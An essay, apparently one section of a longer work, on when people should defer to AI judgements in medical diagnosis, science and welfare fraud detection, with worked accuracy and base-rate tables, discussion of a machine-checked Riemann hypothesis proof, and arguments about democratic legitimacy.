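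Kerasidou and Kerasidou consider Alex John London's objection that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise patients' moods without knowing why it works, so an AI system should not be held to a higher standard. They answer that medical researchers try to close such gaps, for example by running randomised trials, and that accepting something merely because it works is a practical decision rather than a reason to believe it.

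The example of randomised trials does little to support the claim that AI systems lie outside medicine's method. A trial can show that a drug causes patients to recover without showing how, which is roughly London's point about lithium. Researchers can also run randomised trials on AI systems, and a system that does well in one has passed a test that medicine itself regards as among the best.

Their argument works better for diagnosis than for treatment. A correlation may be a very good guide to whether a lump is cancer, because the question is only about what is already there. But suppose doctors give a strong drug only to their sickest patients. A model could learn from the records, correctly, that patients on the drug die more often, and a doctor who stopped the drug for that reason might kill people. To choose a treatment, she needs to know what would happen if she changed it, which a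 model's record of accurate prediction does not establish.

Health systems are adopting AI before philosophers have agreed on when to accept its judgement. Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention that NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's health service, recently approved a system for detecting skin cancer that can also work autonomously.

### The track-record argument

Suppose the system does count as an authority for the doctor with the scan. Preemption is the view that an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them. Zagzebski adapted it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to political authority. She says that replacing reasons does not mean ignoring them. The doctor may still notice that the lump has smooth edges, which is usually a good sign, but she should no longer base her belief on that observation.

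Zagzebski's central argument for this is about track records. Applied to the doctor, it runs as follows:

1. The system is right about scans of this kind more often than she is.
2. If she adopts its answer every time, she will be right as often as it is.
3. If she sometimes sticks to her own answer, she will be right less often than that.
4. She wants to be right as often as possible.
5. So she should adopt its answer every time and let it replace her own reasons.

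We can test this with numbers. Say that the doctor is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the system in 90%, and that their mistakes are independent, so that her being wrong about a case makes the system no more likely to be wrong about it. Over 1,000 cases we should expect this:

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 | 200 |
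| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If she always follows the system, she gets 900 cases right, or 90%. Suppose she thinks it fairer to give both views a chance, and tosses a coin whenever they disagree. They agree on the correct answer in 720 cases. They disagree in 260, and the coin toss gives the correct answer in half of those, which adds 130. Her total is then 850, or 85%, so 50 fewer patients get a correct diagnosis than if she had always followed the system.

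If she tosses a coin whenever she and the system disagree, she is in effect following one of them at random, so she is right 85% of the time, halfway between her own 80% and the system's 90%. This holds whether or not their mistakes are independent. Other compromises that are made without regard to who is right also do worse than always following the system. For example, if she keeps her own answer in a random one out of five disagreements, she gets 88%.

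But premise 3 is true only of a doctor who cannot tell which disagreements she is more likely to be right about. In 80 of the 260 disagreements, she was right and the system was wrong. If she could recognise some of those cases, she might do better than the system, provided she was right more often than it was when she overruled it.

### How sure she should be

The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow. The premises support adopting the system's answer, at least for a doctor with no special insight into the case, but they give her no reason to discard her own view, because she can use it to judge how far to trust that answer.

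The doctor and the system agree in 740 cases and are right in 720 of them, or 97%. They disagree in the other 260, and the system is right in 180 of those, or 69%. A doctor who let the system's judgement replace hers would be 90% sure every time. She would be slightly too doubtful in most cases and much too confident in the 260 where a second scan or a biopsy would help most. Her own opinion is therefore useful even if she never overrules the system, as long as she forms it before she sees the output.

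Jäger reports a more general version of this point from Katherine Dormandy. If you have a reason for a belief and then learn that an authority shares the belief, your reason and the authority's word together can support it better than the authority's word alone, provided that neither makes the other less likely.

Preemptionists reply that this counts the same evidence twice, since a good authority has probably considered your reasons already. This worry is serious when the doctor makes the same mistakes as the system. Suppose she is wrong in all 100 of the cases that the system gets wrong, and in another 100. Then they agree in 900 cases and are right in 800 of them, or 89%, so their agreement is no reason for extra confidence. The system is right whenever they disagree. Something close to this could happen if developers trained the system on diagnoses by doctors who had learned to read scans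 the same way she did.

Jäger is not convinced by the reply. He argues that learning that an authority holds a belief partly for the same reason you do gives you a further reason, rather than repeating the one you already had. This makes sense when a colleague has looked at the smooth edges and agrees that they matter, but the doctor usually can't tell from the system's output whether the edges influenced its judgement.

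### Lange's objections

Lange accepts that preemption looks especially attractive for AI, because some narrow systems are very accurate and do not get tired. But he argues that the usual objections to preemption are more serious for AI than for human authorities.

You may have a good reason that an authority doesn't know about. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense and told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, not knowing whether the instructor had considered any of his calculations. Lange fears that people will be even readier to assume that a system has considered their reasons, because its general success makes it look infallible. Our doctor may know that her patient had an operation two years ago and that the shadow could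 be a scar. If the system received only the image, it could not have taken the operation into account.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, have an answer for some cases. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight and you look up at a clear sky and see nothing, you may trust your eyes. They say that the question is then no longer in the astronomer's domain, because your method of answering it is at least as good as his. Jäger points out that, oddly, the astronomer would also lose his authority on the question if you saw the comet. The answer also doesn't cover the case of the scar, where the doctor has no better method than the system for reading scans but has one fact that it lacked.

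Lange also worries about people who trust the wrong authority and cannot escape its influence. Jennifer Lackey raised this problem for people who grow up among extremists, choose extremists as their authorities and then follow the rule of replacing their own reasons with those authorities' judgements. Jäger replies that such leaders are not really authorities, because they are not better placed to know anything, though he admits that this doesn't help someone who has already chosen one. According to Lange, AI makes the problem harder to notice because systems can shape what people see and don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might reveal a person to be unreliable.

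That second claim is too broad. Many classifiers output a confidence score, and language models' answers often include statements of uncertainty, although these signals can be misleading. A human expert can also be confidently wrong for decades. Lange is more convincing about a bare "yes" on a screen, which looks the same whether the case was easy or borderline.

His remaining objection is that the doctor gives up her own reasons without getting new ones. If a human specialist disagreed with her, she could often work out why, because they would share most of their training. With only a system's output, she may be right more often but understand less about her patients. The track-record argument doesn't address this loss, because it considers only how often the answers are correct. Jäger makes a related point about teachers, who want their pupils to see where they went wrong and would be disappointed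 if they just copied the answer. The patient may not mind, since she mostly wants the right diagnosis, but the doctor has to explain it to her and has to manage without the system when it is down.

Arnon Keren defends preemption with a different argument. When someone tells you something, he argues, they invite you to trust them, and trusting them means lowering your guard, which you haven't done if you still weigh your own reasons. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees and that you can lower your guard partway. Keren's argument is also less persuasive when nobody has invited you to trust them. A colleague might reasonably feel insulted if the doctor double-checked everything he told her, but she can double-check a scanner's results without insulting anyone.

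### Weighing everything

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the system's output is a weighty reason that the doctor adds to her own. In practice he wants her to defer to a proven system by default, and to withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain for which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
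- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- She has reasons of her own that it plausibly did not take into account.

Lange's rule is closer to preemption than it sounds. If none of the four situations applies, the doctor defers, and her observation about the smooth edges does not change her answer. Preemptionists also let people withdraw their trust. Grundmann, for example, allows laypeople to reject an authority's claim if other authorities disagree, if it rests on a logical mistake or if it has false implications in another field. Most of the practical disagreement is about the fourth situation. Lange's rule also covers only whether to defer and not how confident to be, although the doctor's own view helped most with confidence in the calculation.

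To use the fourth condition, she needs to know what information the system had. If it received only the image, anything she learned from talking to the patient is information it didn't have. If it processed the whole medical record, she can't assume it failed to account for the old operation, though she could remove the note about the operation and run the case again to see whether the output changes.

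She also needs some idea of whether her reason is good, and feeling certain is weak evidence of that. Her hospital could record every case in which she and the system disagreed, along with her reason and the biopsy result. After a few hundred cases, she might learn that she is usually right about scars and usually wrong about smooth edges. Few doctors could work this out from memory, because they tend to remember the times they were right.

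*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, notes that doctors learn in training to explain their reasoning to each other, so two equally experienced doctors who disagree may find each other's blind spots. When a doctor and an algorithm disagree, the review finds it unclear how much weight the algorithm's suggestion should carry. A record of how often each was right in past disagreements would at least give the doctor a number on which to base that weight.

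Lange claims that his view also preserves doctors' skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. It might, if they do look for them, but a doctor who defers by default and meets an exception once a month could easily stop looking. Hospitals that want her to keep her skills will probably have to ask her to read some scans before she sees the system's answer. This would also provide the independent opinion that makes agreement between her and the system informative.

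He concedes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. At a minimum, he wants sustained accuracy, a way to keep checking it, and a way for users to tell when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks medical imaging systems can come close to qualifying if they have been through rigorous clinical validation, keep to a well-defined domain and give doctors a way to question odd results. He says much the same of some specialised systems in finance and engineering that auditors check continuously and human experts oversee.

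### What the medical studies measured

Some AI systems now diagnose far more accurately than the doctors they were tested against. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes one such study, published in *Science*. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

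These gaps are much larger than the one between our doctor and her system, let alone the one between Jäger's 80 and 78. On cases like these, a generalist would need a good reason to prefer her own diagnosis. The study gives a specialist less guidance, because the comparison was with generalists. The cases were also simulated, whereas someone treating a real patient has to notice when the patient leaves out the important symptom or mentions it only while leaving, as may happen.

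The two percentages also do not show how often the physicians could have corrected the system. The system was wrong in 17 of every 100 hard cases, and the published scores are consistent with the physicians having been right about all 17 or none of them. A hospital deciding whether to keep a doctor's opinion in the process would need to compare the physicians' and the system's answers case by case.

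The Swedish mammography trial is better evidence about ordinary care. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to have their scans read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for the pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the work of reading scans.

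The trial leaves more doubt about whether the women were better off. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the screening had missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, so a higher detection rate does not necessarily mean that the women benefited.

The trial tested radiologists working with a system. It therefore supports using the two together, much as Ferrario and colleagues suggest, but provides little evidence on whether a radiologist should give up her own judgement when the system disagrees. To find out, researchers would have to compare radiologists who may overrule the system with a group in which the system's answer always stands.

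The 80.5% figure also measures something different from the 80% in the doctor's calculation. It is a share of the cancers, and most women who are screened don't have cancer. If 6 women in every 1,000 have it, a program that always answered "no cancer" would be right in 99.4% of cases and miss every cancer. So before the doctor defers to the source that is right more often, she should ask which mistakes it makes. A system with fewer errors overall could still be the worse guide if more of its errors were missed cancers.

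A welfare official would find it harder than a doctor to learn whether her system deserves this kind of deference. A biopsy can often show whether the doctor or the system was right, but the only answer to check against in a benefit case may be another official's decision. The DWP measures its own model this way. If a system had proved better than the official at spotting fraud, she would have good reason to believe its flags, though this would not give it the authority to stop anyone's payment. To test whether it is better, the office could have the official and the system judge a few hundred claims separately, then ask investigators to establish the facts without seeing either set of judgements.

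## Whether AI changes how knowledge is produced and used in decisions

If the investigators find that the system judges claims better than the official, the office has a reliable way of finding fraud but may have nobody who can explain why it works. Some philosophers think people have often been in this position before, with telescopes, statistical tables and computer simulations. Others think learned models produce a new kind of knowledge, and that the usual reasons for trusting an instrument don't apply to them.

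### One more instrument

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning is new, but also gives some of the best examples against this view. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could properly explain how lenses magnify, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus long before the concept of pH existed. Life insurers have similarly relied on mortality tables, which predict how many sixty-year-old customers will die this year without explaining any of the deaths. Computer simulations involve too many calculations for anyone to follow, but the philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argued in 2009 that simulations needed no new theory of knowledge, because scientists can still interpret both the equations and the method for solving them.

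Duede argues that scientists have a good reason to rely on each of instruments, simulations and experts, but that none of these reasons applies to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. A telescope works because light from Jupiter causes the image, whatever the astronomer believes about optics. A simulation works because its equations have independent support, and a person could in principle do the calculations by hand. An expert is reliable because she has good reasons for her claims. A trained network is a very long mathematical function that nobody derived from a theory. Its developers know exactly what calculations it performs, but they don't know what general rules about proteins or benefit claims those calculations amount to, or when the rules stop applying.

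Good test results don't fully solve this. Developers often end up with several models that do equally well on test data but behave very differently in use. The welfare office, for example, could have two such models, one relying mostly on sudden rises in income and the other on late payroll reports, because the two nearly always occurred together in last year's claims. If a large employer then changes its payroll software and starts reporting late, the second model may flag the employer's entire staff, and the office could not have foreseen this from the test results.

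Mortality tables can fail in much the same way, for example in an epidemic. But a table has only a few columns, so an insurer who hears about the epidemic can guess which rows to distrust. The difference between a table and a network is therefore one of degree, and it matters more for some uses than others. A network is close to an ordinary instrument when people can check its answers another way, as astronomers can by eye when it sorts pictures of galaxies, but much less like one when nobody can.

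### Koskinen's argument about trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, thinks that AI breaks with the past in how scientists depend on each other. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists have to use colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust those colleagues.
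3. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards someone who can answer for what she did.
4. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who built it and do understand it.
5. Nobody fully understands how some AI systems reach their results, including the people who built them.
6. So nobody can fully answer for those results.
7. So scientists who use these systems depend on work for which there is nobody to trust, and the accepted account of trust in science fails to cover what they do.

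The third step depends on the difference between trust and mere reliance. Trust can be betrayed, as when a colleague invents data, whereas you are only disappointed when a shelf you relied on collapses. Scientists limit how much they need to trust each other by keeping records and reviewing each other's papers, but they still have to trust the people who keep the records and write the reviews.

Researchers trust each other's choices. A researcher who sorts tissue images has to decide how to classify borderline ones, and may have to accept more false alarms to miss fewer tumours. Her colleagues trust that she made acceptable choices. If a neural network sorts the images, its developers may have set a general threshold, but nobody can explain what the network treated as borderline.

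Koskinen's example of a system that nobody fully understands is an image classifier. In one experiment, researchers designed a small, psychedelic-looking sticker that made classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. The researchers had a theory about why this worked, but the reason is still not entirely clear. A scientist would probably notice if her classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but she might miss a subtler error with the same kind of cause.

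One possible solution is to treat the scientist and her AI system as a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. Koskinen considers two versions of this idea. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the scientist to be able to respond when something goes wrong in the system, which she often can't do if she doesn't understand how it works. Andy Clark drops this requirement because people don't monitor their own memories either. But scientists don't treat a memory as proof. Historians, for example, check recollections against other evidence because people often misremember.

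Koskinen's argument is about cases where an opaque AI system's output is itself the evidence. She accepts that such a system can safely suggest hypotheses if scientists then justify them without it. She does not claim that the results of AI-based science are false, or that scientists should stop using AI.

### Can the testers answer instead?

*Of opaque oracles* replies that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have shown by experiment that it is reliable for the task. Its example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A biologist can use a prediction without finding anyone who knows how the program arrived at it, as long as she knows that competent people have compared its predictions with measured structures and reported the results honestly. On this view scientists still need to trust someone, but it can be the people who tested the system instead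 of the people who built it. Daria Zakharova goes further and argues that the principles AlphaFold implicitly uses are scientific knowledge, even if no human can know them, as long as they play the right part in the collective work of science.

Juan Durán's *Beyond transparency* also defends reliability over access to the steps, but he argues that a good score is not enough. He discusses a 2016 study in which the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. When they assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first network had not simply memorised the photographs.

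Durán still thinks that the network's classification of a person as a criminal doesn't justify believing that he is one. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either. He therefore looks for several signs of reliability, including technical performance, a sound link to existing science, and a wider community that has tried to reproduce the results and debated them. He also warns that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology reportedly did well in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

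Wu and Zhang's network learned from other people's judgements, as a fraud model does when it learns from officials' referrals. The "criminals" in its data were people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted, so at best it learned what such people look like in the available photographs.

Uwe Peters raises a different objection to Koskinen's argument in *Living with Uncertainty*. Human minds are opaque too, Peters points out, yet scientists trust each other. A radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to the plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't list everything that influenced her. Developers can offer similar evidence by finding the features that seem to have affected a network's output most, hiding them, and checking whether the output changes. Koskinen replies, in a passage Peters quotes, that someone must be able to explain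 the criteria for individual classifications on request. Peters answers that if this means a complete account of what caused the classification, no human scientist could give one either.

Peters is right that demanding full transparency would rule out human scientists as well as AI. But when a radiologist points to plaques to justify a diagnosis, another radiologist can look at them and disagree about whether they support it. It doesn't matter much whether the plaques actually led her to the diagnosis. A highlighted patch on an image may give the second radiologist nothing to agree or disagree with, especially if the network relies on patterns that people don't recognise.

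The testers can't fill this gap, because they can answer for how often a system is wrong but not for whether it is wrong in a particular case. A biologist can often accept that limit, because if a predicted protein shape is wrong, she has a fair chance of finding out when her experiment fails. The cleaner's case is harder, because she needs someone to answer for the judgement about her, and the office may never check it in a comparable way.

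### Illusions of understanding

A reliable tool can also make people think they understand more than they do. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI could bring a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They describe three illusions. Researchers may believe they understand something deeply because their model predicts it accurately. They may mistake the questions AI tools handle well for all the questions worth asking. They may also think a tool has no point of view, when its developers and training data have given it one.

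If most researchers in a field adopt the same AI tools, Messeri and Crockett expect a monoculture, in which a single flaw could affect the whole field's work. Errors would be harder to notice because fewer people would be working in ways that could expose them.

Experiments support the claim that individuals mistake access to knowledge for having it. In several experiments, people who looked up explanations on the internet went on to overestimate what they knew themselves, and students who answered test questions with AI assistance did the same. There is less evidence for the warning about whole fields of science, which is a forecast, though its mechanism is plausible.

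For a welfare office the second illusion is probably the most dangerous. A model that learns from payroll and bank records will find the kinds of fraud that leave traces there. After a few years the office may have detailed statistics on claimants who under-report their wages and almost nothing on employers who help hide wages by paying cash. A minister who reads a report on "patterns of benefit fraud" could forget that it covers only the patterns the model can find. The office can guard against this by also investigating a random sample of claims every year, whatever their scores.

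### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians ran into an extreme version of this problem in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

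On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He published no paper with it, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

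A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of volunteers compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, not an easier one with the same name. Several separately written programs also checked the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

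Checking the Riemann proof with several programs mattered because a success mark from one program is weak evidence. Two months earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had found a bug that let Lean display the marks of a successful check next to a nonsensical proof (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026), though the bug was not in the kernel, the core program that judges whether each step is valid. For the Riemann proof, volunteers exported the raw argument to an inert file, where any malicious code in the original could not interfere, and ran the checkers on that file. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also published the scripts for his own checks so that anyone can repeat them. He found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

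So mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having had to trust Claude, because the proof can be checked without knowing anything about the system's opaque search for it. In Koskinen's terms, people can still answer for the definitions and the checking programs. Although the full justification is far too long for anyone to read, this makes the case easier for her account than the 17 million lines suggest.

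The checks do not explain why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians want a proof partly for its ideas, which may help them with other problems, and a certificate contains none. Rubinstein began writing a guide with the help of AI models, and by 22 November his draft had reached 265 pages. In it he reduced the hypothesis to thirteen smaller claims in classical terms but proved none of them outright. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November, so the first version's length may be a poor measure of how much there is to understand. Torres reports that the mathematician Terry Tao ranks such results by how "digested" they are, with proofs that exist only in Lean as the least digested.

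A proof can also be readable but incorrect. According to Torres, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof on the day of Alpöge's release. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers who had used AI models told Vakil they thought they had found problems.

A certificate also covers only the formal argument, not any explanation that comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof of another AI result, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. Anyone who read the written proof and relied on the certificate would have been relying on a check of a different argument. An office could make the same mistake if it tested its scoring system thoroughly and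 then had a language model write the letters explaining the scores.

### Why the office has no such certificate

A computer could check part of the cleaner's case in the same way. Someone could prove in Lean that the office's software always applies its scoring rule correctly, which would be useful because software errors can cost people money. But the proof would confirm her score of 87 as firmly as anyone else's, because it would start from her recorded income of £2,000 for March, which misrepresents what she earned that month.

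Decisions about people start from records that may be wrong or incomplete, whereas a mathematical proof starts from axioms and definitions that mathematicians have agreed on. These decisions also often depend on terms such as "fraud" or "good reason" that nobody has defined precisely enough for a computer. Fraud, for example, usually involves dishonesty, and a payroll record is not enough to establish whether someone was dishonest.

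In mathematics, checking a proof is much easier than discovering one. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in over 160 years, but volunteers checked the proof in about a day. In a benefit case, the check may be harder than the original judgement. An AI system produces a score in a fraction of a second, but an investigator then has to telephone the employer, read the bank statements and interview the claimant, and can still be wrong.

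Some public decisions rely on predictions that can be checked later. A flood forecast can be compared with what happens, and an office that predicts how many people will claim benefits next winter can count the claims in the spring. These predictions are closer to AlphaFold's than to the judgement on the cleaner, so officials have better grounds for relying on them. But if an office stops someone's benefit because of a prediction, it often doesn't learn whether the prediction was right. The person may give up without appealing, and the office could easily count the lack of an appeal as a success.

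### How a prediction becomes a fact

Since the office can't investigate every claim, it has to know how likely a flagged claim is to be fraudulent. Suppose it handles 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. The system correctly flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and mistakenly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
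| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 people it flags, 900 committed fraud, or about 15%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces more false flags than correct ones. For at least half of its flags to be right while still catching 90% of the frauds, the office would have to cut that error rate to about 0.9%.

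The flags are still useful, because an office that investigated the 5,850 flagged claims would find 900 frauds, while one that investigated the same number at random would find about 58. But the supplier could also truthfully advertise the system as about 95% accurate, since it classifies 94,950 of the claims correctly. An official who sees "95% accurate" next to the cleaner's name might think there is a 95% chance that she cheated, which is about six times the actual chance.

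The value of a flag also depends on whose claims the office checks. Among 100,000 claims of which 10% are fraudulent, the same system would flag 9,000 frauds and 4,500 honest claims, so 67% of the flags would be right. An office that moves a system from high-risk claims to everyone's claims therefore makes each flag much less likely to be right, even if the software does not change.

This information is easy to lose. Suppose an official writes "fraud indicator, March" in the cleaner's file, but leaves out the score and the fact that about 85% of people with such a flag are honest. In June the local housing office receives a copy of the file, and its system flags her too because of the note. She now has flags from two offices and looks much guiltier than in March.

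A second flag would be strong evidence if the two systems made their mistakes independently. A second system with the same error rates would flag 810 of the 900 frauds again, but only about 248 of the 4,950 honest people, so 77% of those with two flags would have committed fraud. But if the housing office's system flags everyone with a note like the cleaner's, the second flag adds no evidence, and the figure is still 15%. A reader can't tell which case applies unless the file records where each flag came from.

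A contributor to a conference panel convened by Rudnicki, Cieślak and Waligórski similarly argues that people treat AI outputs in general as "ground truth" more because the workflow ends inquiry there than because the outputs are truer than other evidence. The contributor argues that accuracy alone cannot justify trusting these outputs, and that people also need records of their origin, a practical way to challenge them, and somebody with a duty to correct them. In the cleaner's case, the office would have to keep the score, the date and the error rates with the note. If an investigator cleared her, the office would also have to tell the housing office, which otherwise has no reason to look at the note again.

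The mistake can also get into the next version of the system. If the developers train it on past files and count every "fraud indicator" as fraud, it will learn to classify honest people who are paid late as fraudsters. It may even score higher in tests than the old version, because the test files contain the same mistake.

### The same mistake in every case

An office that gives up its AI system may well make more mistakes, but those mistakes will vary from one official to another. Suppose 2,000 honest claimants receive their wages late this year, and 40 officials each handle 50 of their claims. If 10 of the officials mistake late wages for undeclared income, 500 people lose their payments. If the office instead blindly picked a system from a market where one in four made the same mistake, the average would also be 500, but the actual number would be either 0 or 2,000.

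Repeated reviews widen the difference between being judged by several officials and being judged by one AI system. If three officials each have a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting an honest claimant, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three suspect her is 1 in 8,000. If a system wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants and her record stays the same, the chance that it flags her all three times is 1 in 20, because it gives the same result each time. Moving to another town won't help her if the office there uses the same system.

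In practice, officials follow the same manual, take the same training course and may share the same prejudices. Their mistakes are therefore not independent, and the true chance is higher than 1 in 8,000. A language model may give different answers when an official runs the same file twice, which can look like two officials disagreeing. But all its answers come from the same training, so a gap in what the model learned about late wages is likely to affect most of them.

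Mistakes that vary between officials are also easier to notice in one respect. If two officials decide similar claims differently, a supervisor has a reason to ask why, and one of them may explain that some employers pay late. When a system treats all 2,000 claimants alike, nobody has that reason to ask. The system can even look fair because it treats like cases alike, and claimants in the same position who compare their results will find that they match.

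But a repeated mistake is much easier to correct once somebody finds it. The office can change the rule and rerun every old claim, and by evening it could have a list of people to review and perhaps repay. With 40 officials, it would have to work out which of them had misunderstood late wages and then reread their files one at a time.

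## Democratic legitimacy: whether better answers give a right to decide

Suppose the welfare office has found its mistake about late wages, repaid everyone it wronged, and now runs the most accurate system in the country. The cleaner can still make her second complaint, that the office had no right to decide her case this way. A minister might reply that the system should decide because it makes fewer mistakes than the officials did. That reply assumes that knowing better gives someone a right to rule, an assumption philosophers debated long before AI.

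### Why being right does not make anyone boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund calls the minister's kind of reasoning the expert/boss fallacy. Experts may be correct, he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better what to do, but he denies that knowing better gives them authority over everyone else.

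Estlund argued against the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that anyone who thinks economists know best, and should therefore have more votes, needs a further premise connecting knowing best with ruling. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, and Estlund thinks it wrong to expect them to accept decisions on that ground. Caplan answered that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), but said that some bosses can justify their authority. A parliament, for example, can say that every citizen had an equal vote in choosing it, and citizens can accept that answer without thinking the parliament wise.

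*Estlund on Epistocracy* breaks the argument for rule by experts into three claims: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny one of the first two claims. Estlund disputes the third, partly because qualified people could not agree on who belongs to the elite. His critics reply that reasonable people can doubt majorities too, so requiring such agreement might leave nobody entitled to rule.

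Estlund's objection still applies to an AI system, even though an office can count the system's mistakes, which is hard to do with an economist's political judgement. People would also have to agree on which mistakes matter most. In the earlier example, the system went through 100,000 claims and flagged 900 frauds and 4,950 honest people. Suppose the office raises the threshold, and the system now flags 600 frauds and 1,000 honest people. It is more accurate, classifying 98,600 claims correctly instead of 94,950. It also misses 300 more frauds and spares 3,950 more honest people, about 13 for each extra fraud it misses. The system's record isn't enough to decide where to put the threshold, because a taxpayer and a claimant could agree on every one of these figures and still disagree about that.

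### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz ties authority more closely to knowledge. On his "service conception", someone has authority over you if you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have by following their orders than by following your own judgement. For example, a ship's captain already has a reason to keep off the rocks, and following a harbour pilot who knows the channel helps her to do it. Raz limits this to matters where acting correctly is more important than deciding for yourself. This would exclude choosing whom to marry, even if a program could choose better than you.

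Under Raz's test, the welfare office's system may have authority over the order in which an official reviews claims, but not over whether she stops payment. She has reason to pay people who are entitled to benefit and to stop paying people who are not. Following the system's instructions about which files to open helps her do that. But if she stops payment whenever it flags a claim, she will cut off 4,950 honest people at the original threshold. She would do much better to check each flagged claim before deciding.

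The test is harder to apply to the cleaner. She has reasons to report her income honestly and to repay anything she owes, and an instruction to send in her payslips by the fifth of each month might help her do both. But when the office stops her payment, it gives her no instruction that she could do better or worse by following.

*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. A retired economist who would spend her tax money more wisely than the government might do more good by keeping it, but she still owes it, because her fellow citizens had the same say as she did in choosing the people who set the tax.

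As Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Raz's account also holds that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. Placani thinks this condition causes trouble for Raz's account in general. The condition does not rule out every opaque system because, as Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, people need only be able to assess an authority's record, not follow its reasoning. But an office that has only ever compared its system with its own officials' decisions has no independent record to show them.

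### The argument from public reasons

Critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without drawing on what political philosophers have written about it, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) complains. One argument that does draw on that work concerns offices and courts, which apply laws that others have made:

1. A public decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the ends that the lawmaker chose.
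2. It must also rest on reasons that fit those ends, by connecting the law to the facts of the particular case.
3. Those reasons must be open to the person affected and to the public.
4. When an opaque statistical system determines a decision, the decision rests on the person's resemblance to people in past cases, and nobody can fully set out what that resemblance is.
5. So a decision that such a system determines is not democratically legitimate, even if it is correct.

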